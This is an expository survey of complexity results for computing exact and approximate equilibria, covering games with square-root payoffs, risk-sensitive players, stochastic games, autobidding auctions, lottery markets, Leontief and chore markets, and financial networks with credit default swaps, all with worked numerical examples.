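Etessami and Yannakakis think it reasonable to conjecture that PosSLP is not in NP. They observe that even the easier problem of testing whether a circuit computes zero is not known to be in NP, and that an NP algorithm for it would imply difficult lower bounds on circuit size. By the theorem behind this observation, at least one of two lower bounds would have to hold. One is that no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits compute the permanent, the polynomial that counts job assignments in the example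 above. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of this in November 2026, as Aaronson reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). An NP algorithm for testing zero would therefore no longer have to imply a new lower bound, which somewhat weakens the observation as support for the conjecture.

The reductions also do not show that strong approximation is NP-hard. A problem about shortest paths illustrates why that matters. Pak proves that it is SQRT-SUM-hard to compare a rational number with the distance between two points, measured along the surface of a four-dimensional polytope. A separate reduction, from the problem of splitting a list of integers into two groups with equal sums, shows that the same problem is also NP-hard. If SQRT-SUM turned out to be easy, the NP-hardness result would still be strong evidence that the distance problem is hard.

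A fast algorithm for SQRT-SUM or PosSLP would not put strong approximation in PPAD either, because the reductions turn a comparison of numbers into a game, whereas a proof of membership would have to turn every game into an End-of-Line instance. The reductions also produce only games that come from circuits without feedback. A machine with exact arithmetic could compute the gate values of such a circuit one after another, so the only difficulty is the size of the numbers. In a general three-player game the gates can form loops, and one has to search for values that satisfy all the conditions at once. A subroutine for PosSLP can compare the numbers that come up during this search, but it does not provide a way to choose which values to try.

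## What changes when the payoff table contains square roots?

Square roots in the payoff table can make the only equilibrium of a two-player game irrational, but finding an exact equilibrium is still PPAD-complete if √2 is the only root in the table. If the table can contain many different roots, the problem becomes at least as hard as SQRT-SUM. It is still in FIXP, but it is not FIXP-hard under SL-reductions. If the payoff formulas take roots of the players' probabilities, the game may have no equilibrium.

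The proofs that the exact two-player problem is in PPAD, such as the one by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, assume rational payoffs. But a table with square roots is also a finite input, because an algorithm can read an entry such as 3/2 − 5√2 as the numbers 3/2, −5 and 2.

### Rounding the payoffs

Square roots make no difference to the search for an ε-equilibrium. Suppose we round every entry of the table, changing each by at most δ. A player's expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so it also changes by at most δ, whatever strategies the players use. If a deviation gains at most ε in the rounded game, it gains at most ε + 2δ in the original game, because the payoffs before and after the deviation can each be off by δ.

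To find an ε-equilibrium, we can therefore round the entries to within ε/4 and look for an (ε/2)-equilibrium of the rounded game. A computer can find the digits of a square root quickly, so this reduces the problem to one in PPAD, for any number of players.

Here is a version of matching pennies with one root in the table, in which player 1 chooses the row and wants to match:

| | Heads | Tails |
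|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | √2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Neither player can stick to one choice in equilibrium, so both must be indifferent. Player 1 therefore chooses heads with probability ½. If player 2 chooses heads with probability q, then √2 · q = 1 − q, so

q = 1/(1 + √2) = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.4142.

If we round √2 to 1.4, we get q = 5/12 ≈ 0.4167 instead. In the original game, player 1 could then gain about 0.003 by always choosing heads, which is below the bound 2δ of about 0.028.

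### One root

The exact equilibrium of this game is irrational, but √2 − 1 is easy to write down. More generally, suppose that every payoff has the form a + b√2 with rational a and b. Sums, differences and products of such numbers have the same form, and so do quotients, because

1/(a + b√2) = (a − b√2)/(a² − 2b²).

We can also easily tell whether such a number is positive. If a and b have opposite signs, we compare a² with 2b². For example, 7 − 5√2 is negative because 49 is less than 50.

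Lemke and Howson's algorithm needs only arithmetic and comparisons. Each point on its path solves a system of linear equations, and the algorithm finds the next point by comparing quotients. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate is a quotient of two determinants. If a determinant's entries have the form a + b√2, so does the determinant, and its two coefficients have only polynomially many bits. The points on the path therefore have short descriptions, and an algorithm can compute the points before and after any given one. The direction of the path depends on the sign of a determinant, which can be found with the same test used to compare quotients.

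The proof that the exact problem is in PPAD therefore still works, using pairs of fractions instead of single fractions. Since rational tables are a special case, the problem is PPAD-complete.

The same argument works for any fixed list of roots. With r different roots, a number may need 2^r coefficients, one for each product of some of the roots. For √2 and √3, these are the coefficients of 1, √2, √3 and √6. Checking whether such a number is positive may take about 2^r times as many digits as before. The numbers of coefficients and digits both stay polynomial as long as r grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

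With three or more players, this method fails even when all the payoffs are rational, because an equilibrium can involve irrational numbers that the table does not list.

### Many different roots

If the number of roots is unlimited, a two-player game can encode SQRT-SUM directly. Suppose we want to know whether √d₁ + … + √d_m is greater than k. Player 2 chooses a number j from 1 to m. Player 1 chooses a number i from 1 to m and also a label, A or B. The payoffs are as follows:

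- If i = j, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 loses 1.
- Player 1 also gets √d_j for choosing label A, or k/m for choosing label B.

Player 1's payoff is a term that depends on i plus a term that depends on the label, so the two choices do not affect each other. As with the blocks in the ten-player game, player 2 must therefore choose all numbers equally often in equilibrium. Player 1 must do the same, or player 2 would avoid the numbers player 1 chooses more often.

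Label A then earns player 1 an average of (√d₁ + … + √d_m)/m, and label B earns k/m. If the sum of the roots is greater than k, player 1 always chooses A. If it is less than k, player 1 always chooses B. (As before, we can detect ties in advance.)

For d = (2, 3) and k = 3, the game is:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1A** | 1 + √2, −1 | √3, 0 |
| **1B** | 5/2, −1 | 3/2, 0 |
| **2A** | √2, 0 | 1 + √3, −1 |
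| **2B** | 3/2, 0 | 5/2, −1 |

Player 2 chooses 1 and 2 with probability ½ each. Player 1 then expects (1 + √2 + √3)/2 ≈ 2.073 from 1A or 2A, and exactly 2 from 1B or 2B. In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays 1A and 2A with probability ½ each, so finding it shows that √2 + √3 is greater than 3.

In games of this kind, the equilibrium probabilities are always 0 or 1/m, so they are rational and easy to write down. Finding them, however, requires comparing a sum of square roots with an integer. The game with one root has an irrational solution, but the comparisons it requires are easy.

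If the exact problem for payoff tables with many square roots were in PPAD, SQRT-SUM would be in both NP and coNP, by the same argument as for three-player games. The same would follow if strong approximation were in PPAD, because an error of 1/(3m) is small enough for us to distinguish a probability of 0 from one of 1/m.

An ε-equilibrium may have the wrong label. For √3 + √20 + √23 and k = 11, choosing B instead of A lowers player 1's payoff by only about 0.000006. For rational two-player tables, an ε with polynomially many bits is enough to rule out a wrong label. Proving the same for tables with roots would put SQRT-SUM in P, because polynomially many digits would then always be enough to compare the sum with k.

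In a two-player game with many roots, Lemke and Howson's path still exists, and we can describe each point on it briefly by listing which inequalities hold with equality there. The only new difficulty is finding the signs of determinants that contain roots. A machine that does each exact arithmetic operation in one step can find these signs in polynomial time, by computing the roots to exponentially many digits. A polynomial-time algorithm for PosSLP would therefore put the problem of finding the supports of an equilibrium in PPAD. This does not follow for three-player games, because the search for an equilibrium there may not reduce to following such a path.

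### In FIXP, but not FIXP-hard

An algebraic circuit can compute the payoffs with root gates and then apply Nash's function, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP however many roots the table contains. For three or more players, the problem is FIXP-complete, as it is for rational tables.

Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game whose payoffs contain square roots cannot be FIXP-complete under SL-reductions. Let K be the set of all numbers we can get from the rational numbers and the roots in the table by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The proof that a rational two-player game has a rational equilibrium still works if we replace the rational numbers with K. Once we know the supports, the equilibrium conditions are linear with coefficients in K, so they have a solution with coordinates in K.

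The *degree* of an algebraic number is the lowest degree of any polynomial with rational coefficients that has the number as a root. For example, √2 has degree 2 and √2 + √3 has degree 4. Every number in K has a degree that is a power of 2, because adding a square root either leaves the dimension of K over the rational numbers unchanged or doubles it, and the degree of each number must divide this dimension.

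Now consider the following function on the interval [1, 2]:

F(x) = x + (2 − x³)/12.

It rises from about 1.08 to 1.5, so it maps the interval into itself. Its only fixed point is the cube root of 2, which has degree 3. If an SL-reduction turned this function into a two-player game with square roots in its table, every equilibrium of the game would have a coordinate y with

∛2 = a · y + b

for some rational a and b. But one of the equilibria has all its coordinates in K, so ∛2 would be in K too. This is impossible, because 3 is not a power of 2.

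This proof needs no unproved assumption about complexity classes. It also extends to more powerful reductions, in which an algebraic circuit maps a solution back to an equilibrium. A circuit with root gates could compute ∛2, so for these reductions we replace ∛2 with the root of x⁵ + x⁴ − 1 between 0 and 1. Bubelis's construction gives a three-player game in which this root is a probability in every equilibrium. The circuit cannot compute it from numbers in K, because it can produce only numbers expressible in radicals, and this root is not expressible that way.

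The degree argument does not apply to approximation, since 1.26 is a rational number close to ∛2. It therefore leaves open whether strong approximation for these two-player games is FIXPa-hard.

### Roots of the players' probabilities

So far, expected payoffs have been ordinary averages of the entries in the table. Players who care about risk may also consider how much their payoffs vary. A common measure is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If a player gets 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)), so the formula takes the square root of an expression that contains a probability.

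The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so no fixed factor limits how much it stretches distances. But it is still continuous enough for weak approximation, because

|√x − √y| ≤ √|x − y|.

If x ≥ y ≥ 0, then (√x − √y)² is at most (√x − √y)(√x + √y) = x − y, so √x and √y differ by at most √(x − y). Knowing x to within ε² is therefore enough to compute √x to within ε, and this takes only twice as many bits.

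Some formulas with square roots change the difficulty of finding an equilibrium very little. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, study players who want to keep their costs low. One way to rate an uncertain cost is by the square root of the average squared cost. Minimising this root also minimises the average squared cost, so the equilibria are those of the ordinary game with every cost squared. Finding one is therefore in PPAD for two players and rational costs.

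### A game with no equilibrium

The situation is different if players rate a cost by

mean + γ · standard deviation,

where γ > 0 measures how much they dislike risk. Mavronicolas and Monien prove that the following game, which they adapt from one that Crawford published in 1990, then has no equilibrium. These are costs, so lower numbers are better. (Subtracting a constant from all of their costs and rescaling them gives this simpler table, and does not affect anyone's preferences.)

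| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Let γ = 1, and let q be the probability that player 2 chooses left. Player 1 rates top at q + √(q(1 − q)) and bottom at 2(1 − q) + 2√(q(1 − q)). Both ratings equal 1.2 at q = 4/5. With ordinary expected costs, player 1 would rate any mixture of two equally rated strategies the same as either one. But here a 50–50 mixture has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.66, so player 1 rates it at 1.26, which is worse than either pure strategy.

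Player 1 therefore never mixes. Player 1's best response is top when q is below 4/5 and bottom when q is above 4/5. Player 2's best response is left against top and right against bottom. But player 1's best response is bottom against left and top against right, so no pair of strategies is stable.

The lack of an equilibrium is due more to how the rating curves as a player changes the mixture than to the square root. If mixtures are worse than the strategies they combine, the best response jumps from one pure strategy to another, and Brouwer's theorem no longer applies. Mavronicolas and Monien show that the game also has no equilibrium if players rate costs by mean plus γ times variance. That rating contains no root, since the variance is the square of the standard deviation and a polynomial in the probabilities.

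If players like risk, the curve bends the other way. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, consider players who maximise a rating V of their payoffs, such as mean plus standard deviation. If V is concave in a player's own probabilities, so that a mixture is never worse than the average of its parts, every game has an equilibrium. The proof replaces each player's strategy x with the strategy z that maximises

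V(z) − |z − x|².

The second term makes the maximum unique, so the point that attains it depends continuously on everyone's strategies. The fixed points of this function are the equilibria. For ordinary expected payoffs, it is the projection function from the proof that Linear-FIXP equals PPAD, with the payoffs halved. Fiat and Papadimitriou conclude that finding an equilibrium is in PPAD if an algorithm can do the maximisation efficiently. Their proof relies on approximating Brouwer fixed points being in PPAD, so it supports the claim for approximate equilibria, not exact ones.

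### How often do equilibria fail to exist?

Fiat and Papadimitriou also argue that risk aversion removes mixed equilibria from almost all games. They prove this for strictly convex ratings, under which mixing two strategies with different payoff distributions always makes a player worse off. Only pure equilibria can then remain, and about 37% of large random games have none.

Mavronicolas and Monien point out that mean minus variance, Fiat and Papadimitriou's main example, is not strictly convex in this sense. Two strategies can have different payoff distributions with the same mean and variance, and mixing them then leaves the rating unchanged. The conclusion still holds for this rating by a separate theorem of Brautbar, Kearns and Syed.

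The square root does make a difference when players dislike risk only slightly. *(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations* (Georgiou, Mavronicolas and Monien, 2020) studies two-player games with only two possible costs, say 0 and 1. Let x be a player's probability of incurring cost 0. If players rate their costs by the mean plus γ times the variance, with γ ≤ 1, the rating always improves as x increases. The equilibria are then the same as for ordinary expected costs, so they always exist.

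With the standard deviation, no γ is small enough to guarantee this. Even for γ = 0.1, players rate a 0.1% chance of paying nothing and otherwise paying 1 at about 1.002, which is worse than paying 1 for certain, because the square root rises steeply near zero. Georgiou and colleagues show that for every γ > 0 other than 1, some game with two possible costs has no equilibrium. If γ is greater than 1, there is such a game with only three strategies per player.

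### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

When equilibria may not exist, finding one is not a total search problem, so it cannot belong to PPAD or FIXP. Mavronicolas and Monien prove that even deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is NP-hard if players rate their costs by the mean plus γ times the standard deviation. The problem remains NP-hard when all the numbers in the table are small.

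The reduction starts from a logical formula with m variables, written as a list of clauses. Each player can choose a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause, or one of two extra strategies that form Crawford's game. If both players choose literals, each loses 1, or 2 if the literals contradict each other. A player who chooses a variable or a clause against a literal loses m if the literal belongs to it and loses nothing otherwise.

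If some assignment satisfies the formula, both players can choose at random among its m true literals. Each then loses exactly 1 every time, so there is no risk. A player who switched to a variable or a clause would lose at least 1 on average, because the opponent chooses a literal from that variable or clause with probability at least 1/m.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, the players' assignment leaves some clause without a true literal, and a player can choose that clause without penalty. The two extra strategies do not lead to an equilibrium either, because Crawford's game has none.

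Fiat and Papadimitriou had earlier sketched a proof of NP-hardness for mean minus variance. Mavronicolas and Monien report gaps and errors in it, which Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged but thought they could repair.

### Rating each strategy separately

*Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) uses another definition of equilibrium for players who care about risk. Players rate each of their pure strategies separately, considering only the randomness of the opponent. A profile is an equilibrium if every pure strategy that a player uses has that player's best rating. This definition suits fictitious play, a learning process in which players respond to how often the opponent has made each choice. A mixed strategy is then a record of past choices, and no player has to rate the risk of their own mixture.

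With this definition, Crawford's game has an equilibrium. For γ = 1, player 1 chooses top with probability ½ and player 2 chooses left with probability 4/5. Player 1 rates both pure strategies at 1.2, and player 2 rates both at 2. Player 1 would rate the mixture at 1.26, but that no longer matters.

Applying the projection function proves that such equilibria exist in general when players use the mean and standard deviation. The proof requires only that each pure strategy's rating be continuous and not depend on the player's own probabilities, with the sign reversed for costs. A circuit can compute the mean, then the variance, then its square root, so the exact problem is in FIXP for any rational γ and any number of players. The inequality for roots also implies that finding a point that the function moves only slightly is in PPAD.

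A two-player game with whole-number payoffs can now have only irrational equilibria. In the only equilibrium of Crawford's game with γ = ½, player 1 chooses top with probability (49 − √33)/74 ≈ 0.585 and player 2 chooses left with probability (49 + √33)/74 ≈ 0.740.

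## Does an irrational solution make a problem FIXP-hard?

An irrational solution does not make a problem FIXP-hard. The only positive solution of x = 1/(1 + x), for example, is the irrational number (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, whose digits are easy to compute. To prove that a problem is FIXP-hard, one has to turn every algebraic circuit into an instance of it. Researchers have done this for several auctions and markets, and for networks of banks that insure debts. The values of Shapley's stochastic games can also be irrational, but they are probably easier to approximate than three-player equilibria. For some markets, FIXP-hardness is still an open question.

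### Shapley's stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. Two players move between finitely many states. In each round they choose actions at the same time, and these actions determine how much player 2 pays player 1 and where the game goes next. The game stops in each round with probability at least q, for some fixed q > 0. The value of a state is the expected total payment to player 1 starting from that state if both play optimally.

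The values satisfy a fixed-point equation for each state u,

x_u = Val(B_u(x)).

Each entry of the table B_u(x) is the immediate payment for a pair of actions plus the expected value of the next state, and Val is the value of the one-round game with this table.

Etessami and Yannakakis construct a state whose value contains √a, for any whole number a > 1. For a = 2, the rules can be as follows:

- If both players choose action 1, the game moves with probability 7/32 to a final state that pays player 1 one unit, stays where it is with probability 1/16, and otherwise stops.
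- If both choose action 2, the game moves to the final state with probability ½ and otherwise stops.
- If they choose different actions, the game stops.

Let x be the value of this state. Player 1 should choose action 1 with the probability p that makes player 2 indifferent:

p(7/32 + x/16) = (1 − p)/2 = x.

So p = 1 − 2x, and substituting this gives 4x² + 44x − 7 = 0. The positive root is x = 4√2 − 11/2 ≈ 0.157.

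For a general a, the value is d + e√a, where d and e are rational and e is positive. A start state can lead to one such state for each aᵢ, with probabilities inversely proportional to the e's. Its value is then D + E(√a₁ + … + √a_n), where D and E are rational and easy to compute. Comparing this value with D + Ek shows how the sum of the roots compares with k, which solves SQRT-SUM, so comparing a value with a rational number is SQRT-SUM-hard.

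Approximating the value is easier. The function on the right of the fixed-point equation is a contraction with factor 1 − q, and linear programming can evaluate it in polynomial time, so strong approximation is in PPAD. In the example, starting from x = 0 and applying the function three times gives 0.1522, 0.1567 and 0.15685. (If q is exponentially small, this simple method can take exponentially many rounds.)

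The exact problem is in FIXP. Etessami and Yannakakis did not know how to compute Val directly with a small algebraic circuit, so they added the players' strategies as variables and applied Nash's function to them in each state. But the problem is unlikely to be FIXP-hard, because an SL-reduction from three-player games would put strong approximation of the equilibria of those games in PPAD, and SQRT-SUM and PosSLP would then be in both NP and coNP.

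### Bidders who take part at random

Online advertisers often limit their spending by *throttling*, which means keeping their bids fixed but taking part in the auctions only with some probability. A single random decision determines whether an advertiser bids on all the items or none. In a throttling equilibrium, no advertiser's expected spending exceeds their budget, and any advertiser with money left over takes part with probability 1.

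Suppose A bids 1 and 2 on two items, B bids 2 and 1, and each has a budget of ½. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. When A takes part, A wins the second item for 2, and also wins the first item for 1 if B stays out. If the probabilities of taking part are a and b, the expected payments are

a(3 − b) for A and b(3 − a) for B.

Both must equal ½, because anyone who took part with certainty would spend at least 2. Therefore a = b and a² − 3a + ½ = 0, so a = (3 − √7)/2 ≈ 0.177.

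This irrational number is easy to approximate. The more often B takes part, the less A wins and spends, so A can afford to take part more often. If we start with both probabilities at 0 and repeatedly raise them to the highest affordable level, we get 0.1667, 0.1765 and 0.1771. Shimizu reports that Chen, Kroer and Kumar proved that first-price throttling always has a unique equilibrium, which may be irrational, and that an algorithm can approximate it in polynomial time.

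In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest competing bid, or nothing if there is no competitor. With the same bids and budgets, A and B now each pay 1 if both take part and otherwise pay nothing. The equilibrium condition is

ab = ½.

Any a between ½ and 1 is possible, with b = 1/(2a). Shimizu uses this example to show how an auction can compute a reciprocal, since b must equal 1/(2a) once other auctions fix a.

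### Reciprocals instead of products

Shimizu computes squares with the gate 1/(1 + u) and *clipped affine gates*, which add rational multiples of their inputs and a constant and cut the result off at 0 and 1. An auction that can compute reciprocals therefore does not need a separate way to multiply. The *reciprocal gate* 1/(1 + τu) can replace 1/(1 + u) for any fixed positive rational number τ, so exactly solving generalized circuits with reciprocal and clipped affine gates is FIXP-complete for every such τ.

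The squares come from the identity

1/(c + x) + 1/(c − x) = 2c/(c² − x²).

Adding the two reciprocals removes x itself and leaves x² in the denominator. Taking another reciprocal moves x² to the numerator. The construction uses c = 1 + 2/τ, which is 3 when τ = 1. Each squaring takes seven gates for any τ. Products follow from squares, since xy = 2((x + y)/2)² − x²/2 − y²/2.

If τ were 0, the reciprocal gate would always output 1. Only clipped affine gates would remain, so the problem would be in PPAD. Any positive τ makes the problem FIXP-complete.

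The equation x = 1/(1 + x) is a circuit with a single reciprocal gate whose output is also its input. It has an irrational solution, but one gate cannot simulate every other circuit. Sometimes even an unlimited number of nonlinear gates is not enough to do so. For example, if a circuit may use only the gates min(1, 2 − u − v) and 1/(1 + ¾u), setting every variable to 2/3 always solves it, because both gates output 2/3 when all their inputs are 2/3. If we add a gate that always outputs 1, the problem of solving these circuits becomes FIXP-complete.

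### From gates to auctions

The second-highest bid is the largest value obtained by taking the smaller bid from each pair of bids, so it is a piecewise-linear function of the bids. The second-price rule itself therefore does not give a reciprocal, and a reduction has to get its nonlinear gates from the equilibrium conditions.

One source is pacing with a return-on-investment constraint, where each advertiser scales its bids by a factor between 1 and 1 + δ. Advertisers try to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the items are worth to them. An advertiser who pays less than they are worth must use the highest factor, 1 + δ.

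Suppose an advertiser values one item at 1 and ties with a rival for it at a price of α > 1. The advertiser also gets a surplus of δ/2 from an item that nobody else wants. Winning a share s of the contested item costs s(α − 1) more than it is worth. If the advertiser's factor is below 1 + δ, the gains and losses must cancel, so

s = δ / (2(α − 1)).

The share therefore depends on the reciprocal of α − 1. For δ = 1 and α = 1.8, it is 0.625.

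The full construction gives a gate x = G(u) for which the inverse function, not G itself, contains the reciprocal:

G⁻¹(x) = 2 − 4x/3 − 1/(1 + x/2).

Shimizu inverts G with a loop. Given x, require

y = G(z) and z = z + y − x, cut off at 0 and 1.

If z is strictly between 0 and 1, the second equation gives y = x. The same holds at z = 0 and z = 1, because G(0) = 1 and G(1) = 0. So G(z) = x, and therefore z = G⁻¹(x). A clipped affine gate can then extract the reciprocal.

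Earlier work had used a kind of product instead. In a Bayesian first-price auction, bidders know their own values but have only beliefs about the others' values, and a strategy assigns a bid to each possible value. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete in one such model. A bidder must beat all the others to win, so when values are independent, the probability of winning is a product of the probabilities of beating each of them. The proof uses gates for (1 + u)(1 + v)/4, 1 − u and doubling.

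Huang, Liu and Yan (2026) build these same three gates in *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria*, which covers the same three auction models as Shimizu and one more. Two of the models concern sellers who advertise products in ranked slots. Each product pays the next lower bid that belongs to a different seller. For example, if the bids are 10, 8, 6 and 4 and all but the third belong to one seller, the prices are 6, 6, 4 and 0. The two papers prove the following results about exact equilibria:

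| Model | Shimizu | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price pacing, return-on-investment constraint | FIXP-complete | FIXP-complete, even with at most two interested bidders per item and four items per bidder |
| Ranked slots, budgets | FIXP-complete | FIXP-complete, even with a fixed limit on products per seller |
| Ranked slots, return-on-investment constraint | left open | FIXP-complete |
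| Second-price throttling, budgets | FIXP-complete, even with at most three bids per item | FIXP-complete, even with at most three bids per item and four items per bidder |

Huang and colleagues also prove that approximating the factors or probabilities to within a given distance of an exact equilibrium is FIXPa-complete in all four models.

Small changes to an auction can greatly change how hard it is to compute an equilibrium. With budgets instead of return-on-investment constraints, the exact second-price pacing problem is only PPAD-complete. With budgets and first-price auctions, the pacing factors are unique and can be computed in polynomial time. For ranked slots, where exact equilibria can be irrational, Huang and colleagues cite polynomial-time algorithms for any fixed number of advertisers.

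### Sharing rooms by lottery

Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a way to assign n goods, such as rooms, to n people without real money. Each person gets one unit of an artificial currency to spend on probabilities of receiving the rooms, and each person's probabilities must add up to 1. In equilibrium, everyone buys the best lottery they can afford, and everyone's probabilities of getting any given room also add up to 1.

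Vazirani and Yannakakis showed that finding an exact Hylland–Zeckhauser equilibrium is in FIXP and conjectured that it is FIXP-complete. Shimizu still lists this as an open problem, but Liu, Tao and Yan (2026) prove the conjecture in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*. The problem is hard even if we ask only for the probabilities, not the prices.

Reciprocals are again the key. Suppose someone spends their whole budget on a cheap room with price 1 − a and an expensive one with price 1 + b. If h is the probability of getting the expensive one, then

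h(1 + b) + (1 − h)(1 − a) = 1,

so h = a/(a + b).

Liu and colleagues start from a three-player game and first express its equilibria as fixed points of polynomials of degree at most 2, without max or division. To compute an absolute value, they use a variable χ between 0 and 1 with the fixed-point equation

χ = χ + (t² − χ²)/2.

Its only solution is χ = |t|, and (t + χ)/2 is then max(t, 0).

They then turn the polynomials into a network in which each node i has a positive value r_i. An edge from i to j, with a rational weight λ, adds

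λ/(r_i + λr_j)

to a total at node i and subtracts the same amount at node j. Each node's total must be zero, unless its value is at the end of its allowed interval. Small groups of nodes act as gates. In the final market, prices represent the node values, buyers with two kinds of room provide the reciprocal terms, and the requirement that every room be fully assigned balances the totals.

Connecting two gates can disturb them, because an edge that reads a gate's output also changes the total at that node. An exact reduction, unlike an approximate one, cannot tolerate even small disturbances. Liu and colleagues choose the weights and the numbers of parallel edges so that each group of gates passes on only a small fraction of its own disturbance. The sum R of all the disturbances then satisfies R ≤ R/2, so R is zero and every gate is exact.

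Rough approximations can still be easy to find. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a solution in which nobody overspends by more than about 0.0756 or could gain more than that from another lottery they can afford. The problem is PPAD-hard for some smaller constant error.

### Markets with fixed recipes

An Arrow–Debreu market is an exchange economy described by what people own and their utility functions, instead of by formulas for excess demand. Buyers with *Leontief* utilities want goods in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe.

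A market with two goods and three people can have only an irrational equilibrium:

- Person 1 owns one unit of the first good and wants the goods in the ratio 1 : 2.
- Person 2 owns half a unit of the second good and wants the ratio 2 : 1.
- Person 3 owns half a unit of the second good and wants the ratio 1 : 1.

Let the second good cost 1 and the first cost r. Person 1 has r to spend, and a bundle of one unit of the first good and two of the second costs r + 2, so person 1 buys r/(r + 2) bundles. Adding up everyone's demand for the first good gives

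r/(r + 2) + 1/(2r + 1) + 1/(2r + 2) = 1,

which simplifies to 4r² + r − 2 = 0. The only positive solution is r = (√33 − 1)/8 ≈ 0.593. A price of zero for either good would lead to more demand than supply.

Garg, Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod proved in 2017 that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-hard for Leontief utilities. *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* (2026) reviews this result and earlier work that places the problem in FIXP for all *piecewise-linear concave* utilities, under conditions that guarantee an equilibrium. These utilities consist of flat pieces, each less steep than the last, and include Leontief utilities. But if the number of goods is fixed, polynomial-time algorithms exist for all piecewise-linear concave utilities. The example with √33 therefore belongs to a family that can be solved in polynomial time, even though its solution is irrational.

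Many economic models use utilities with *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES),

u(x) = (a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_n x_n^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The elasticity 1/(1 − ρ) measures how readily a buyer replaces one good with another. Leontief utilities are the limit as ρ goes to −∞. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) lists exchange markets with elasticity of at least ½ (ρ ≥ −1) among the cases with efficient algorithms. For every fixed rational ρ below −1, even finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

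The exact problem for CES utilities is in FIXP, but Shimizu lists its FIXP-hardness as an open question that reciprocal gates do not resolve. The hardness proof for Leontief utilities does not resolve it either, because a CES buyer with finite ρ still substitutes one good for another when prices change.

Irrational prices also occur in markets for chores, where people earn money by doing work they dislike. *The Complexity of Computing a Competitive Equilibrium in Fisher Markets with Chores* (2026) gives an example with two people who each need to earn 1. Doing amounts x₁ and x₂ of two chores costs one of them √(x₁² + x₂²) in effort and the other √(x₁² + 2x₂²). If there is one unit of each chore and r is the ratio of their prices, equilibrium requires

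4r³ − 3r² + 3r − 2 = 0.

The only solution, r ≈ 0.6996, is irrational. The paper uses this example to explain why an exact solution needs a class such as FIXP, and proves that the problem is in FIXP for every rational exponent above 1. An irrational solution does not show that the problem is FIXP-hard.

### Banks that insure debts

Suppose several banks owe one another money. A bank that cannot pay in full pays the same fraction of each debt, its *recovery rate*. With ordinary debts, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute rates that are consistent with one another. *Credit default swaps* make this harder. In a swap, one bank promises to pay another if a third defaults, in proportion to the third bank's shortfall.

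Three banks are enough for irrational rates. Bank A has ½ in cash and owes 1 to bank B. Bank B has no cash and owes 1 to bank C. Bank A has also sold C a swap that covers B's debt, so A owes C another 1 − b, where b is B's recovery rate. B's only income is what A pays it, so b equals A's recovery rate a. A's rate is its cash divided by its debts:

a = ½ / (1 + 1 − b) = ½ / (2 − a).

This gives a² − 2a + ½ = 0, so a = 1 − √½ ≈ 0.293. A pays about 0.293 to B, which passes it on to C, and A pays about 0.207 directly to C.

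Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre (2021) prove in *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Financial Derivatives* that finding exact recovery rates is FIXP-complete. A swap provides multiplication, because its seller pays its own recovery rate times a third bank's shortfall. Division is harder to reproduce without risking division by zero, so the reduction uses square roots instead. Strong approximation is FIXPa-complete, and *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (2023) notes that this also holds if banks pay their debts in order of priority.

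Ioannidis and colleagues also identify a type of cycle through swaps that can force the rates to be irrational. For networks without active swaps on any cycle, they show how to compute rational rates using a subroutine that solves PPAD problems. But repeated multiplication can make these fractions exponentially long, so even this problem is not quite in PPAD.

A regulator who wants to know how much a bank can repay needs the true rates. Rates that almost satisfy the equations may be far from the true ones, and can be much easier to find. In *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, Čertík (2026) allows each bank's rate to differ by up to a constant E from the one that its assets and debts imply. Finding such rates is PPAD-complete for every rational E below about 0.253 and takes polynomial time for every rational E above about 0.283. At E = ½, it is enough to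 assign a rate of ½ to every bank whose own cash does not cover its debts.

### Refinements of Nash equilibrium

For three or more players, strong approximation is FIXPa-complete for trembling hand perfect equilibria and, in games with successive moves, for proper equilibria. Hansen and Lund had already proved this in 2018 for proper equilibria in games given by payoff tables. Hardness follows immediately, because any algorithm that finds one of these equilibria also finds a Nash equilibrium. The difficult part is showing that the additional conditions do not make the problem harder.

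For proper equilibria, the usual method sorts all of a player's pure strategies by payoff and assigns probabilities to them. In games with successive moves, a player may have exponentially many of these strategies. Zhang and colleagues prove that computing a response with the standard version of this method is #P-hard in some games with private information.

Zhang and colleagues explain their alternative for a player who makes d independent yes-or-no choices. With d = 50, there are about 10^15 pure strategies, but only 50 possible individual mistakes. The player ranks these mistakes from the one that lowers the payoff least to the one that lowers it most, and makes them with probabilities ε, ε², …, ε^d. Zhang and colleagues show that, if ε is small enough, some distribution over all the pure strategies gives each mistake its assigned probability and also makes worse strategies much rarer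 than better ones. The players' expected payoffs depend only on the probabilities of the individual mistakes, so an algorithm never needs to write down the full distribution.

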